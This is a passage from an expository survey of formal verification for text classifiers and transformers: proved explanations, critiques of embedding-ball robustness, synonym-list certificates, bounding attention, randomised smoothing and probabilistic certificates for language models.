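1. It merges neurons that behave similarly over the perturbation set and adds an interval that covers the resulting error.
2. It tries to prove on this smaller network that the feature can vary. A successful proof also holds for the original network, because the interval covers everything the original could output.
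3. If the proof fails, it runs the counterexample on the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation.
4. Otherwise, it splits some of the merged neurons again and repeats the check.

This reduced the computing time by 36% to 56%, but explaining a traffic sign still took nearly three hours on average, down from six and a half.

Other methods save time by using proofs that need less computation. Boumazouza and colleagues add up worst-case contributions, and their method found explanations averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds on a convolutional traffic-sign network, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+. They also computed explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10.

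The largest network in these experiments, used in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), has 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 ReLU nodes. It has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as the largest text classifier from 2021, but the results show that a valid explanation may reveal little at this scale. For three images of handwritten digits, the standard method took about four hours per image and kept an average of 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no counterexamples and ran out of time on every pixel in the explanation, so many of them may be irrelevant.

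De Palma and colleagues therefore separate pixels whose role is unknown from those where the verifier finds a counterexample. If a check runs out of time, they mark the pixel as unknown but let it vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The average explanation was slightly larger, at 457 pixels, but 207 of them now had a counterexample, and it took only 74 minutes to compute. The guarantee is unchanged because the verifier has still proved that all the pixels outside the explanation can vary together.

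Most of these methods don't look for the smallest explanation, which an ORE requires, because the number of checks can grow exponentially. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) make the search manageable by restricting the network to a sum of small parts, each of which takes only a few features as input.

On nine sets of tabular data, such as credit applications and medical records, explanations from a method that frees one feature at a time were on average between 8% and 160% larger than the smallest explanations. It's unclear how well a network restricted to adding up separate contributions from each feature would suit text, where the effect of a word can depend on many others. Such a network could not represent how "not" reverses "dreadful".

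Little of this later work deals with text. Bassan and colleagues ran one language test, on a benchmark called safeNLP, and computed each explanation in less than a second. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the inputs to safeNLP's networks as points in a 30-dimensional space, each representing a whole sentence. The explanations, which averaged 6.67 features, are therefore lists of coordinates and don't show which words mattered. Bassan and colleagues also assume that small changes in this space preserve a sentence's meaning. *NLP Verification* (2024), which describes the methodology behind the benchmark, warns that no embedding can guarantee this.

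Of these methods, the 2021 experiments are still the largest in which a proved explanation consists of words. To explain larger language networks, researchers have weakened the guarantee or narrowed the claim. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling to certify how stable an explanation is, and tests this on images and language. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) keeps formal proofs but applies them to small circuits within a network, for example to show that a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple program on a specified set of inputs.

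## Does staying close in the embedding space mean keeping the meaning?

Safe radii and guaranteed explanations both rely on the assumption that a small move in the embedding space leaves the meaning of a text roughly unchanged. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska rejected this assumption in *The King Is Naked*, although their earlier work had relied on it. They proposed testing how well a classifier handles specific linguistic changes, such as negation. Other researchers have kept the proofs and looked for better regions to apply them to.

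### What a ball around a word contains

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska distinguish two notions of robustness. Let f be the classifier, x the point that represents a text, and Ball(x, ε) the ball of radius ε around x, in which every word can vary.

- **Continuous robustness:** f(x′) = f(x) for every point x′ in Ball(x, ε).
- **Discrete robustness:** f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Ball(x, ε) that consists entirely of vectors of real words.

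Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, because the ball contains every text that the discrete definition covers. The converse is false, because almost every point in the ball corresponds to no word, and a small pocket of such points with a different label is enough to rule out a certificate. A verifier could in principle use a region shaped to exclude the pocket, but such shapes take too much computation.

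This objection doesn't make any certificate false. Points without words can only make the certified region smaller than it needs to be.

Another objection is that word-by-word changes cover very little of what people can do with language. A certificate for "the movie was good" may extend to "the film was nice", but La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that it guarantees nothing about "an enjoyable thriller". Padded to the same length, that phrase is a point in the same space. But the word at each position is unrelated to the one it replaces, so a ball large enough to reach the phrase would probably also contain "the movie was bad".

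The most damaging objection is that words with opposite meanings can be close together in embeddings such as GloVe. If "bad" lies inside the ball around "good", a certificate for "the movie was good" proves that the classifier also labels "the movie was bad" as positive, which is a mistake. A larger certified radius is then worse, and training a network to have one teaches it to ignore the difference between the two words. Tighter bounds or faster computers would not help, because the proof is already correct.

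### Robustness to a linguistic rule

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska replace the ball with a linguistic rule, which rewrites a text to introduce a chosen phenomenon, such as negation. In a film review, a negation rule could turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". Rules can add and remove words and can change the correct label.

In the definition, an *oracle* determines the correct label of each new text. The oracle is an idealised judge that always solves the task correctly and rejects texts to which the task doesn't apply. For example, an oracle for film reviews would reject a recipe. A rule may produce only texts that the oracle accepts.

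Let p be the model's performance on the task, S′ the set of texts that a rule R produces from a text s, and p′ the performance on a text in S′. For a small tolerance τ, the model is *semantically robust* for R and s if

average of p′ over S′ ≥ p − τ

Applying the rule to a whole test set gives a global version of the same property. If a classifier labels 90% of ordinary reviews correctly and τ is 0.05, it must label at least 85% of the rewritten ones correctly.

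Semantic robustness requires correct labels rather than constant ones, so a program that always prints "positive" no longer passes. It would be right on only half of a balanced set of negated reviews.

The definition of semantic robustness allows failures. If a rule produces 10,000 texts and the classifier must be right about 85% of them, it can get 1,500 wrong, including the ones that matter most. Semantic robustness therefore measures average performance, whereas a certificate rules out every failure in a set. Semantic robustness does the same only if the definition requires the classifier to be right about every text. In that case, it is equivalent to discrete robustness when the rule replaces words with their neighbours and the correct label stays the same. No rule can make it equivalent to continuous robustness, because rules produce words and most points in a ball don't correspond to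 any word.

If a rule produces a finite list of texts, we can run the classifier on all of them and calculate the average exactly. But the result applies only to that list, and people can express negation in many other ways.

The oracle is also unavailable in practice, since anyone who had one could use it as the classifier. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used sentence templates with labels fixed in advance for their experiments. One template for negation, labelled positive, can produce "This horror movie is not extremely bad". Many readers would hesitate to call that a favourable review, yet a classifier that labels it negative counts as wrong. The definition treats the correct label as certain, but in practice the label is the template writer's judgement.

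### How small classifiers handled negation and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained 20 networks of each of four designs on the SST film reviews. The designs were fully connected, convolutional, LSTM and self-attention. A self-attention layer lets the representation of each word draw on all the others. Each network had about 40,000 parameters, and all four designs averaged about 90% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

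The templates covered negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. Negation reverses the sentiment of a sentence. Mixed sentiment combines praise and criticism but leaves the overall verdict clear, as in a good film with a bad plot. The sarcasm templates included a request to throw a long film into the ocean.

The table shows the average accuracy on the templates, first for ordinary networks and then for networks whose training data included extra examples of the phenomenon. Random guessing would score 0.50.

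| Design | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.49 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Convolutional | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| LSTM | 0.48 → 0.64 | 0.51 → 0.64 | 0.56 → 0.48 |
| Self-attention | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.62 |

Negation scores below 0.50, such as 0.40, are compatible with a network that reacts mainly to individual words. A classifier that judged "not bad" by the word "bad" alone would get nearly every negated sentence wrong.

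The extra examples helped the LSTMs with negation and mixed sentiment but made them worse at sarcasm, and they did almost nothing for the fully connected and convolutional networks. They came from a collection of difficult sentences that Barnes and two colleagues published in 2019. The collection had at most about 1,000 examples per phenomenon, compared with about 112,000 training samples from SST, so La Malfa and Kwiatkowska multiplied them. Multiplying them by 500 brought no improvement, 750 produced the gains in the table, and 1,000 or more made the results worse. Because the gains appeared in such a narrow range, they may partly result from choosing the best setting. In a separate comparison of 30 networks with and without the extra examples, accuracy on negation rose from 0.49 to 0.55, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 0.90 to 0.88.

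La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested networks trained with interval bounds to be robust in the continuous sense. These were mostly no better than ordinary networks. On the templates for mixed sentiment, the fully connected ones scored below 0.30, compared with 0.47 for ordinary training. On negation, the convolutional ones scored between 0.47 and 0.50, up from 0.38 but still no better than guessing. The training covered L∞ distances of only 0.001 and 0.01 in an embedding with a diameter of about 3.17. Boxes this small probably contain few words besides the original, so there was little reason to expect the training to help with negation.

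The results also depend on the test sentences. The ordinary fully connected networks scored 0.40, 0.47 and 0.51 on the templates for the three phenomena, but 0.63, 0.70 and 0.71 on sentences from the 2019 collection. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that none of their ordinary networks could recognise any of the phenomena, which seems too strong given the scores on the 2019 sentences.

The sarcasm scores are especially hard to interpret because both published example templates are negative. If the others are too, a classifier that always answers "negative" would score 100%. One group of convolutional networks averaged 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.40, as we would expect if some labelled almost everything negative and others almost everything positive.

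The strongest support for the critique comes from BERT, which had learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text before training on reviews. It matched the small networks' 90% accuracy on ordinary reviews, but it scored 79% on the negation templates, 70% on mixed sentiment and about 85% on sarcasm. Two classifiers with equal test accuracy can therefore differ by more than 30 percentage points on negation.

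La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's advantage comes mainly from its earlier training on unlabelled text. A very deep LSTM without such training scored 0.58 on negation, far below BERT, which fits this explanation. But the LSTM scored 0.67 on mixed sentiment, close to BERT, so the explanation has less support there.

All these models are small by current standards, so their scores are no guide to how today's language models handle negation or sarcasm.

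### Small distances and lost syntax

The critique leaves open whether richer embeddings would solve the problem. BERT computes a vector for each word that depends on the rest of the sentence, whereas GloVe gives each word one fixed vector. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2022) compares the two kinds of representation by checking how well they preserve grammar when a few words change.

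They used *probes*, which are separate networks, each trained to extract one kind of information from a representation that stays fixed. One probe reconstructed the syntax tree, a record of which words depend on which others. The others identified each word's part of speech, the root of the tree (often the main verb) and the tree's depth. The sentences came from six collections of English text with annotated grammar.

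To alter a sentence, La Malfa and colleagues replaced a few words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. They generated several candidates and preferred those that changed many words but disturbed the syntax tree as little as possible. For each sentence, they recorded the largest drop in the probe's performance across several of these alterations, then averaged the drops.

With at most two words replaced, accuracy in finding the root fell by 44 percentage points for GloVe, 53 for Word2Vec (another embedding with fixed vectors), 50 for BERT and 53 for RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). Yet the representations of the altered sentences stayed close to those of the originals. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Counter-fitted GloVe vectors did worse on every measure and were just as fragile.

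Most of the grammar stayed the same and the vectors stayed close, so these results don't show that distance is a bad measure of how much a sentence has changed. But the probes still failed, which means that a small move can be enough to disrupt what a later network extracts. The probes may be partly at fault, since they had about 10 million parameters and were trained only on unaltered sentences.

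Some of the altered sentences were also very odd. In one, a windpipe cell became a "windpipe cubicle". "Cubicle" is a noun like "cell" and a synonym of one of its senses, but nobody would use it for a biological cell. A drop in performance on such sentences is weak evidence of how a model handles normal English.

### Certificates for lists of synonyms

Listing the permitted replacements for each word addresses the problem of opposites more directly. Jia and colleagues did this in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), three years before the critique. They enclosed the vectors of all the words on each list in a box, applied interval propagation to these boxes, and trained the network to keep the bounds tight.

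The boxes still contain points that match no word, but the guarantee is about the listed words, so anyone can read the list and judge whether the label should stay the same. If "bad" isn't on the list for "good", the guarantee doesn't cover it, however close the two vectors are.

Also in 2019, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues took synonyms from a paraphrase database and kept only those with matching parts of speech (*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*). They also checked every permitted combination of changes to see how many failures an ordinary attack would miss. The results below are for SST networks trained to resist attacks.

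| Permitted changes | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after checking every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Single characters | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |

The attack found most of the failures caused by swapping synonyms, but it missed the great majority of those caused by changing characters, because there are many more combinations of character changes.

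The quality of a synonym list depends on its source. In one of the failures that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found, replacing "loudly" with "aloud" in the phrase "fails loudly in execution" changed a film review's label from negative to positive. The classifier is clearly wrong, since the film still fails, but "aloud" is a poor substitute. Even good substitutes can change the correct answer in some tasks. For example, replacing "good" with "best" may change whether one sentence follows from another.

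Many synonym lists are also built from embeddings, so they too depend on distance. *SAFER* (2020) treats two words as synonyms if their counter-fitted GloVe vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and connects further words through chains of such synonyms. The meaning can drift along a chain, because two words that each have a similarity of 0.8 to a third can have a similarity of only 0.28 to each other. *S-GBT* (2026) still defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a certain Euclidean distance, so whether "bad" counts as a synonym of "good" depends on the embedding.

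Synonym lists also leave the objection about paraphrases unanswered, because no sequence of one-word replacements turns "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller".

### Which sentences does a verified region contain?

Casadio and colleagues, in *NLP Verification*, deal with paraphrases by using sentence embeddings, which turn a whole sentence into a single vector. Sentences of any length then lie in the same space, and a region can contain several ways of asking the same question. They call the mismatch between regions of the space and the sentences that people intend them to represent the *embedding gap*, and measure it with three percentages:

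- **Verifiability** is the share of regions for which a verifier proves that the label is constant.
- **Generalisability** is the share of new sentences with the intended meaning whose vectors fall inside the regions.
- **Embedding error** is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong category.

They tested two classifiers that could serve as safety filters for a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. Each is a two-layer network that receives 30 numbers from a sentence encoder. The proofs cover these small networks but not the encoder.

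Casadio and colleagues made new sentences by automatically altering existing ones, for example by adding typing errors or by dropping and reordering words. The table compares three ways of drawing a region around a sentence. All the proofs come from ERAN, a verifier that uses linear bounds.

| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: new sentences inside |
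|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The proof results for the smallest cubes are excellent, but only 10 of 11,209 altered medical queries fell inside them, so the certificates cover almost nothing a user might type. Cubes ten times as wide contain many more sentences, but their volume in 30 dimensions is 10³⁰ times as large, and the verifier could prove very little about them.

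To build the boxes in the last row, Casadio and colleagues alter a sentence in several ways, embed all the versions, rotate the axes for a tighter fit, and draw a box around the embeddings. For robot questions, these boxes have about the same volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more of the new sentences and are slightly easier to verify.

A better verifier and better training both increase the share of boxes that can be verified. The complete verifier Marabou verified 11.69% of the boxes for robot questions and 61.57% of those for medical queries. Training on the most damaging points in such boxes raised these figures to 45.12% and 82.24%.

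The share of new sentences inside the boxes is probably inflated, because the same kinds of alteration produced both the boxes and many of the test sentences. It also includes sentences in boxes that could not be verified. In a later experiment with more varied rewordings, Casadio and colleagues counted only the verified boxes. For the classifiers with the highest verifiability, these contained about 22% of the reworded robot questions and 71% of the medical queries.

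Embedding errors were rare. At most 3 of the 3,400 regions for robot questions contained a sentence from the wrong category, and none of the medical regions did. One of the misplaced sentences was "You a liar", an altered version of "Are you a liar". However, this measure can only detect errors among the sentences tested.

The boxes also inherit any mistakes in the rewordings. Casadio and colleagues describe a user who says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. Two people checked a sample of machine-written rewordings of robot questions. One judged that 78% still had the right label and the other 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones. This is the problem of the missing oracle again, since a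 region can represent a meaning only if someone can reliably decide which sentences share it.

### Do points between words mean anything?

The critique treats points that match no word as linguistically meaningless. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, including La Malfa, tested how language models respond to such points. They mixed the vectors for "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and inserted the result into a question in place of a word. The models included versions of Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral, all with their original weights.

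Llama 3's answer to whether the mixture was red shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the proportion of "bananas" increased, but its answer to whether the mixture was a fruit was "yes" at every point. Several models gave green as the mixture's most common colour near the midpoint, although they associated apples with red and bananas with yellow. When Marro and colleagues prompted the models to repeat the mixed word, only words related to apples and bananas became likely, which suggests that the mixture was not simply the vector of some third word.

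They found similar behaviour when they varied the weight a model gives each token, as if the token lasted for a shorter or longer time. When a sentence contained "apple" four times, Llama 3 counted one, two, three or four fruits depending on this duration. Across 200 such counting tasks and several models, there were almost three times as many different answers as a fixed count would produce.

These findings weaken the claim that a label change at a point between words is just an accident of geometry. In these models, some points that match no word behave like concepts, so a failure there may reflect something the model has learned. But the experiments don't show that points elsewhere in the ball behave this way. A straight line between two related words is a tiny part of the ball, and a verifier has to consider the worst point in any direction.

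We also can't determine the right label from these findings. People have no concept of a fruit halfway between an apple and a banana, so nobody can say whether "green" is a mistake.

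## Can these proofs reach transformers and large language models?

In 2020, La Malfa and colleagues certified convolutional networks and LSTMs and left attention-based networks to future work. Those networks include transformers, such as BERT and the models behind today's chatbots, which have an attention layer in every block. Researchers have since extended bound propagation only to small transformers. Certificates exist for models with billions of parameters, but they cover either a vote over the model's outputs on many altered texts, or random changes to a text instead of the worst possible change.

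### What makes attention hard to bound

An attention layer, through which each token draws on the others, usually has several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update a token with query q, the head compares q with the key k_j of every token j. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of the values v_j:

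score s_j = q·k_j / √d

weight a_j = e^{s_j} / (e^{s_1} + … + e^{s_n})

output = a_1v_1 + … + a_nv_n

Here d is the number of entries in q, and n is the number of tokens.

An ordinary layer multiplies varying inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies varying quantities by each other, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. LSTM gates do this too, but attention does it for every pair of tokens.

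Suppose a query and a key have one entry each and come from the same word, as happens when a word attends to itself. One coordinate x of the word's vector lies between 1 and 3, the query is x, and the key is 4 − x. Both then lie between 1 and 3, so interval propagation puts their product between 1 and 9. But the query is large only when the key is small, so the true product x(4 − x) stays between 3 and 4. The computed interval is eight times as wide as the true range.

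Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first verification algorithm for transformers. They enclose each product between two planes. If q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U, two planes are always above the product:

qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U

qk ≤ k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L

In the example, the first plane gives 2x + 1 and the second gives 9 − 2x. Each can be as large as 7, though for different values of x. Shi and colleagues always use the first. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two. Any weighted average of two valid upper limits is also a valid upper limit, and weighting these two equally gives 5 for every x.

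| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 9 |
| One plane on each side | 3 | 7 |
| Equal mix of two planes | 3 | 5 |
| True range | 3 | 4 |

The smaller of the two upper limits, U₁ and U₂, would be tighter still, but it is not linear, so passing it on to later layers would take a lot of computation. It equals U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). Liu and colleagues replace this ReLU with a line of slope α, which gives the mix (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. They can then choose α with existing methods for ReLU networks.

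Better planes can't remove all of the difficulty. Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if both vary in boxes and one supplies the query. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee an error below 1/200 of the output's range when the attention scores can move by a moderate amount.

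The worst case for one head is much easier to compute if each token comes from a list of substitutes, such as synonyms. Let h_j be the number read from token j's value. The output is at least λ exactly when the sum of the terms e^{s_j}(h_j − λ) is at least zero. Once we fix the query, each term depends on only one token, so we can pick the worst substitute for each token separately. A text of 20 tokens with 10 candidates each has 10²⁰ possible versions, but there are at most 2,000 pairs of a query and a key to check for each λ. This shortcut works only in the first layer, because each vector in later layers depends on many words.

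The softmax causes less trouble. If we bound each weight separately, we lose the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose there are three weights, the first between 0.45 and 0.6, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and the third between 0.15 and 0.25. From these intervals alone, the second weight could exceed the first. But the first and third weights are at least 0.45 and 0.15, so the second can't be above 0.40 and is always smaller than the first. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) introduced tighter bounds for the softmax, and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) gives the tightest bounds possible from intervals on the scores. If the values are fixed, the worst case occurs when the tokens with the largest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. A head with n tokens therefore has only n + 1 cases to check.

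Depth makes all these errors worse, because each block starts from the loose bounds of the one before it.

### How far worst-case proofs have come

Shi and colleagues' method allowed at most two words to change. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues extended the approach to longer sentences in which every word can change. They used zonotopes, which describe a set as a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, the query is 2 + e and the key is 2 − e. Because both contain the same factor e, the verifier can track how they change together.

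*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes an exact method, but for transformers that use sparsemax, a simpler function, in place of the softmax.

Liu and colleagues tested their mixed planes on transformers with one, two, three and six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. They trained one model of each kind on SST and one on Yelp, a collection of customer reviews. The standard transformers used a simplified form of normalisation, the step that rescales vectors between layers. For each model, they ran 140 checks in which one word's vector could move within an L1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates.

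They report the largest radius they could prove, not the share of texts certified at a fixed radius. With one layer, the mixed planes made little difference. With six layers, the radius was up to 3.6 times as large as with the method of Shi and colleagues, and with TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. The optimisation raised the average time per check on the six-layer SST model from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. The factors of 3.6 and 2.7 are maxima, and the typical gain may be modest. In a separate test on the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, the mixed planes raised the proven margin by only 0.5% on average, a tighter softmax bound by 1.2%, and both together by 1.6%.

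Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, used zonotopes to certify that swapping gendered words does not change a prediction. Their method has four steps:

1. They train an embedding that pulls pairs such as "man" and "woman" together and pushes unrelated words apart, and then freeze it.
2. They train a transformer on US census records, rewritten as sentences, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
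3. For each test sentence, they compute the certified L∞ radius ε with every word free to move.
4. They certify the sentence if ε is at least 0.0003. Within that distance lie the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female", which they treat as equivalent.

Chen and colleagues certified 90% of 50 sentences for a model with eight blocks but only 12% for one with ten, although both models had a test accuracy of 88%. They can't say whether the larger model is less fair or only harder to verify. Swapping the gendered words in each sentence and running the model would help distinguish the two, and would take little computation if a sentence has only a few such words.

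A high score would also be weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. The embedding makes "male" and "female" almost identical, so replacing one with the other barely changes the classifier's input. The certificate also doesn't cover facts that correlate with gender, such as occupation.

The same method certified 50% of 50 sentences for a three-block detector of toxic comments. For this task, a word's nearest neighbours were not reliably equivalent to it. The neighbours of "gay", which is not an insult in itself, included "bi" and the word fragment "ker". Chen and colleagues left out larger pre-trained models such as BERT because they considered them intractable to verify.

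The largest transformers with certificates of this kind are versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests one with 124 million parameters and one with 355 million. It uses a richer kind of zonotope that can represent products exactly. The product in the earlier example becomes 4 − e², and since e² lies between 0 and 1, this gives the true range of 3 to 4.

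Propagating such sets layer by layer still certified nothing in the last two layers of a four-layer toy transformer. Zhang and colleagues instead approximate all the preceding layers with one linear function of the input and add a bound on the error. The first three rows of the table show how often they could certify that a token's attention stays strongest on the same token, and the last row covers the whole model's output. The attack column is an upper limit on what any method could certify.

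| Model and property | Certified | No failure found by attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million: attention, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, 124 million: attention, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2, 355 million: attention, second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2, 124 million: next token, among 20 candidates | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The last row covers 50 texts and only the 20 tokens the model ranked highest. For the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the certified share falls to 40%.

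Only the result in the first row is strictly proven. The others depend on an estimate of the linear approximation's error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that bounds this error, but they used a tighter estimate from sampled points, which they doubled for safety when testing the whole model. They found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a small BERT model, which supports the estimate but doesn't prove it.

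### Voting over altered copies of a text

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common label. It computes the certificate from the size of the majority, without using bound propagation.

SAFER makes random copies of a text by replacing each word with a random choice from its list of synonyms, then takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions for the copies. Suppose that every list has 10 words, and someone swaps two words of the text for synonyms whose lists each share 9 words with the original word's list. The distributions of random copies of the old and new texts then overlap by 0.9² = 81%. If 75% of the copies of the original are classified as positive, at least 75 − 19 = 56% of the copies of the new text are too, so the vote stays the same. With five swaps, the overlap falls to 59% and the lower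 bound to 34%, which is too low to guarantee a positive majority.

Other versions hide most of the text. If each copy shows 5 random words out of 50, any two changed words are both hidden in about 81% of the copies. A majority of 75% is again enough, whatever the new words are, so these versions need no list of synonyms. However, the classifier has to classify a text from only five of its words.

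In practice, we have to estimate the size of the majority from a sample. If 750 of 1,000 copies are positive, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives a true share of at least 69% with 99.9% confidence, which is just enough to cover the two synonym swaps.

Smoothing works for a model of any size because it only has to run the model. But the guarantee covers only the vote, so a single run of the original classifier on the changed text may still give a different label. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that the vote also works poorly if the model's average performance on altered texts is poor. They add that smoothing needs many runs for each prompt and applies mainly to classification.

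### Certificates for random changes to a prompt

Zhou and colleagues ask how often a random change alters the answer, instead of considering the worst case. They tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks in which the first generated token gives the answer. Format changes alter the layout of the prompt, and text changes add typing errors, markup or special characters, but neither kind rewords the question.

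The certificate compares the correct answer's lead over its rivals with how much the changes reduce it. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lies 3.16 or more standard deviations from its average at most 10% of the time. Suppose that an answer leads by 2.0, and that random changes lower the lead by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. In at least 90% of cases, the lead then falls by less than 0.5 + 3.16 × 0.4 = 1.76, so the answer stays correct. The average and the standard deviation must be known or estimated from samples.

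The average effect is often not zero, so Zhou and colleagues also correct for it by fitting a linear function that predicts the shift in each answer's score and subtracting the prediction. The table shows the average share of prompts with a certificate before and after this correction.

| Model | Format changes: before | Format changes: after | Text changes: before | Text changes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
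| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Only the "before" columns describe the original models, because the correction produces a different model, which is usually somewhat worse on unaltered prompts. Llama's accuracy on those prompts fell by an average of 16% with the correction for text changes. The shares are also not typical of all tasks, because Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which the models did well but the changes lowered accuracy.

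The certificates allow a failure rate of 10%. That rate is reasonable for accidental typing errors, but someone who can try many versions of a prompt may find one of the failures. Changes from a different source, such as another keyboard layout, could also have a different average effect.

### Replacing the transformer with something simpler

Another way to avoid bounding attention is to prove properties of a simpler model that behaves almost identically. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time and multiplies its current vector of state weights by a matrix for that token. Researchers have long had algorithms for comparing and checking such machines.

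Agarwal and colleagues start with a transformer with one attention layer and rewrite attention as a running average. If the tokens so far have a total weight of 3 and an average value of 0.2, a new token with weight 1 and value 1.0 raises the average to (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.0)/4 = 0.4. This rewriting is exact in principle, but their published formula divides by the total weight one time too many.

The second step is usually an approximation. Researchers build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, fill it with the model's outputs on the combined texts, and compress it into an automaton with a chosen number of states. A property of the automaton carries over to the transformer only if the compression error is too small to affect that property.

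The table grows exponentially with the length of the text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, beginnings and endings of two tokens each would require about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer. They expect any method that captures a transformer's full output distribution to face a similar trade-off.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* makes the substitution on a much smaller scale, inside a model the size of GPT-2. The task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The method removes the normalisation layers and replaces an attention head with a short program, so the part to be verified has no query-key product. A solver then proved in 67 seconds that this part chooses correctly for every prompt on a list of 1,280. The proof covers only the rebuilt model and those prompts, and the solver found a counterexample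 outside the list.

### Computing power and the choice of changes

The models Zhou and colleagues tested have about 65 times as many parameters as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but they are still small compared with the leading language models. Much of this gap is due to the computation required. Zhang and colleagues needed about 45 minutes per eight-token text to certify attention in the second layer of the 355-million-parameter model. Tighter bounds and faster hardware would help, as they have since 2020.

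They would not make the certified regions more useful. In the GPT-2 tests, each coordinate could move by at most 0.002, which Zhang and colleagues put at 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Even a perfect verifier could therefore prove results only for the original text.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a region that contains real alternatives to a sentence, using five paraphrases and a small BERT model. This region was up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual one. The paraphrases all had to have the same number of tokens, and the certificates covered only the first layer's attention, not the model's answer.

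Smoothing and random certificates avoid the computational limit, but someone still has to choose the synonyms, the number of changed words or the mix of typing errors. This is harder for a chatbot than for a film review classifier, because which changes are harmless depends on the request. Replacing "brief" with "short" is harmless when a user asks for a brief summary, but it changes the question when the user asks what "brief" means. A chatbot also has no label that should stay the same, since two good replies can differ in every sentence.

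## What can be guaranteed about text that a model generates?

A chatbot's reply has no label to hold constant. If someone asks how to clean a kitchen counter, a good answer could begin with "You should" or "To clean". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, and many of them may be equally good.

We could treat each token as a separate classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. However, each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a proof that the tenth token stays the same applies only if the first nine also stay the same.

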